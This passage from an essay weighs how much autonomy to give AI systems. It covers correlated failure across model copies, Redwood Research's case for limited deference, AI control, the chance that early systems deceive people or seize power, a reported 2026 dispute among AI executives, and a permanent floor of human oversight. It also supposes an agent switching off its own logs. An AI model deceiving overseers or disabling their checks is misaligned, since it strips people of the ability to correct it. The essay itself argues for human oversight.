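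Copying also changes the effect of granting autonomy, because permission for an AI model may apply to thousands of copies at once, whereas a driving licence adds only one driver to the road. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one of the large tasks in the table. If their errors are independent, about two will fail, at a cost of $100,000, and more than ten will almost never fail. If they instead share a flaw that has a 0.2% chance of affecting them all, usually none will fail, but one time in 500 they all will, at a cost of $50 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the value-of-checking calculation gives the same result for both.

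Copies also have advantages. When a developer corrects a flaw in a model, every copy can get the correction, while a teacher has to explain the same mistake to each new class. A team can also let ten copies work with less oversight before extending the permission to 1,000. If a shared flaw costs $50,000 per copy, finding it in the first ten limits the loss to $500,000 instead of $50 million.

An AI system's good behavior in tests may not reflect its intent, so a clean record can justify less trust in the system than it would in a pupil whose motives the teacher understands.

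Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing an AI system with an experienced professional. People trust doctors and lawyers with discretion partly because they can lose their licences or be sued, and the essay argues that no such accountability applies to Claude. That would be too strong a claim about AI systems in general, since California suspended Cruise's permits and customers can sue companies. But the penalty falls on the company and may not affect how the system behaves until the company changes it. Liability can therefore give a company a reason to supervise its systems well, but it can't replace that supervision.

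### When to defer to AI systems

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what to do when people can no longer keep up with AI systems. In full deference, AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. The essay argues that avoiding deference will become increasingly uncompetitive because human work will be too slow. It also predicts that control, meaning safeguards that would work even if the AI system were trying to defeat them, will become infeasible once systems are capable enough.

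Redwood advises deferring only to systems slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than the best human experts. Such systems are easier to oversee on any given task, less likely to be secretly working against people, and less able to take power if they are. Schools and hospitals do nearly the opposite with learners, usually giving the most capable the most freedom. In Redwood's plan, the first systems would help decide whether people should build and trust more capable ones.

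The plan relies on the hope that reasonably trustworthy systems will make their successors more trustworthy, so that the initial flaws shrink over time. The essay's author is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how hard it is. Given a good start and only about a month's lead over other dangers, the author puts the chance that the systems manage the risks successfully at perhaps over 90%.

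That estimate is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that developers have already got the good start. The essay also mostly sets aside the possibility that the first systems are deceiving people, which it regards as a large part of the difficulty. It says that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks and that gaining more time would be far better.

I think the hardest problem is the evidence, because the work that people would hand over is open-ended and they can't easily tell whether an AI system has done it well. They would be like the reviewer with a catch rate of 0.05, and would have to judge the systems mainly by their work on easier tasks. Partial deference is easier to defend. Redwood describes letting AI systems take over some tasks while people keep control of others, much as supervisors entrust junior doctors with one activity at a time.

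Even under full deference, Redwood does not want people to give up authority permanently. It wants the systems to keep accepting correction from some group of people or a structure that people ultimately run. It also wants people to keep making the decisions about long-run values, such as how to govern the Earth.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, takes a more gradual approach, in which Claude gets more autonomy as trust in it grows. Expanding autonomy in steps gives people a chance to stop after a bad result, but the principle doesn't determine how much evidence each step needs. Anthropic generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, but it keeps a few "hard constraints" that prohibit especially high-stakes behaviour outright. These constraints are useful, but a permission that the model can't change is a stronger safeguard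 because it doesn't rely on trusting the model to obey.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the leading AI companies began to dispute publicly whether people should ever hand authority to AI systems. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company.

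According to Mills, supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop driving altogether. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

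Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said more autonomy in driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish is clearly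 desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also said that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. It is fair to judge all of the companies by this test, including Anthropic, since each sells systems that take over work from people. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The three executives' public statements differ less than the headlines suggest, because none of them defended government by AI. Amodei's denial doesn't settle what some Anthropic employees believe privately.

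The self-driving argument works well for driving because people broadly agree that fewer deaths are better, researchers can count crashes, and a regulator can take the cars off a road within days. It works much less well for deciding how to spend a health budget, because people disagree about what a good result would be. For example, more data can't settle whether a year of life for a child should count for more than a year for a pensioner.

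An AI system that is given a task can also end up governing without anyone deciding that it should. If a program scores applications for public housing and officials always follow its scores, the program effectively decides who gets a home. A city that wants officials to make that decision would need to check how often they depart from the scores, and whether they have the time and information to do so.

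### Decisions that should keep a permanent floor

A permanent minimum of human oversight is easiest to justify for decisions about oversight itself. These include who can stop an AI system, what it has permission to do, who can alter its logs, and what goes into training its successor. Overseers can still discover that an agent wrongly deleted a file, but if it wrongly switches off the log, they may miss every later mistake. An AI system can propose changes to oversight and explain its reasons, but a person should decide.

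The second group is irreversible actions that could cause very large losses, such as releasing a dangerous biological design, which nobody can recall afterwards. Because such disasters are rare, even a long record without one is poor evidence that one won't happen.

Decisions about laws, rights and the distribution of wealth also need a minimum level of human oversight, because the people who have to live with them have a claim to take part in them, even if an AI system would decide more competently. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. Even if the systems derived their rules from human values, people would need to be able to change the rules, because people's values differ and change.

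The main objection to a permanent floor on oversight is that it can cause deaths. If an AI system reliably makes better medical decisions than doctors, requiring a doctor's approval will lead to some deaths when doctors wrongly overrule it or take too long. This is a good argument against requiring approval of every decision, but a floor can take other forms. Although people would not want a passenger to confirm each time a driverless car brakes, they can still keep the power to take the cars off the road, as California's regulator did on freeways. For frequent or urgent actions, the floor could therefore be the power to stop the system and withdraw permission. Approval in advance could be required only for rare decisions that can wait.

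Weapons are a harder case because the decisions can be urgent and irreversible. Mills reports that Amodei argued in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. On that view, an adversary's choice could end a minimum requirement for human oversight. AI research faces the same pressure. According to Open Magazine, Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. A permanent minimum of oversight in either field probably needs a similar agreement, since each side will otherwise have a reason to abandon it first.

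A floor on oversight, meaning a list of decisions that always need a person's approval, also does little good if the people approving them can't judge them. An official who signs 200 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The law requires her approval, but she may catch almost none of the errors. With four decisions a day, she would have two hours for each and could ask for independent advice. The list should therefore be short enough for people to examine each decision properly.
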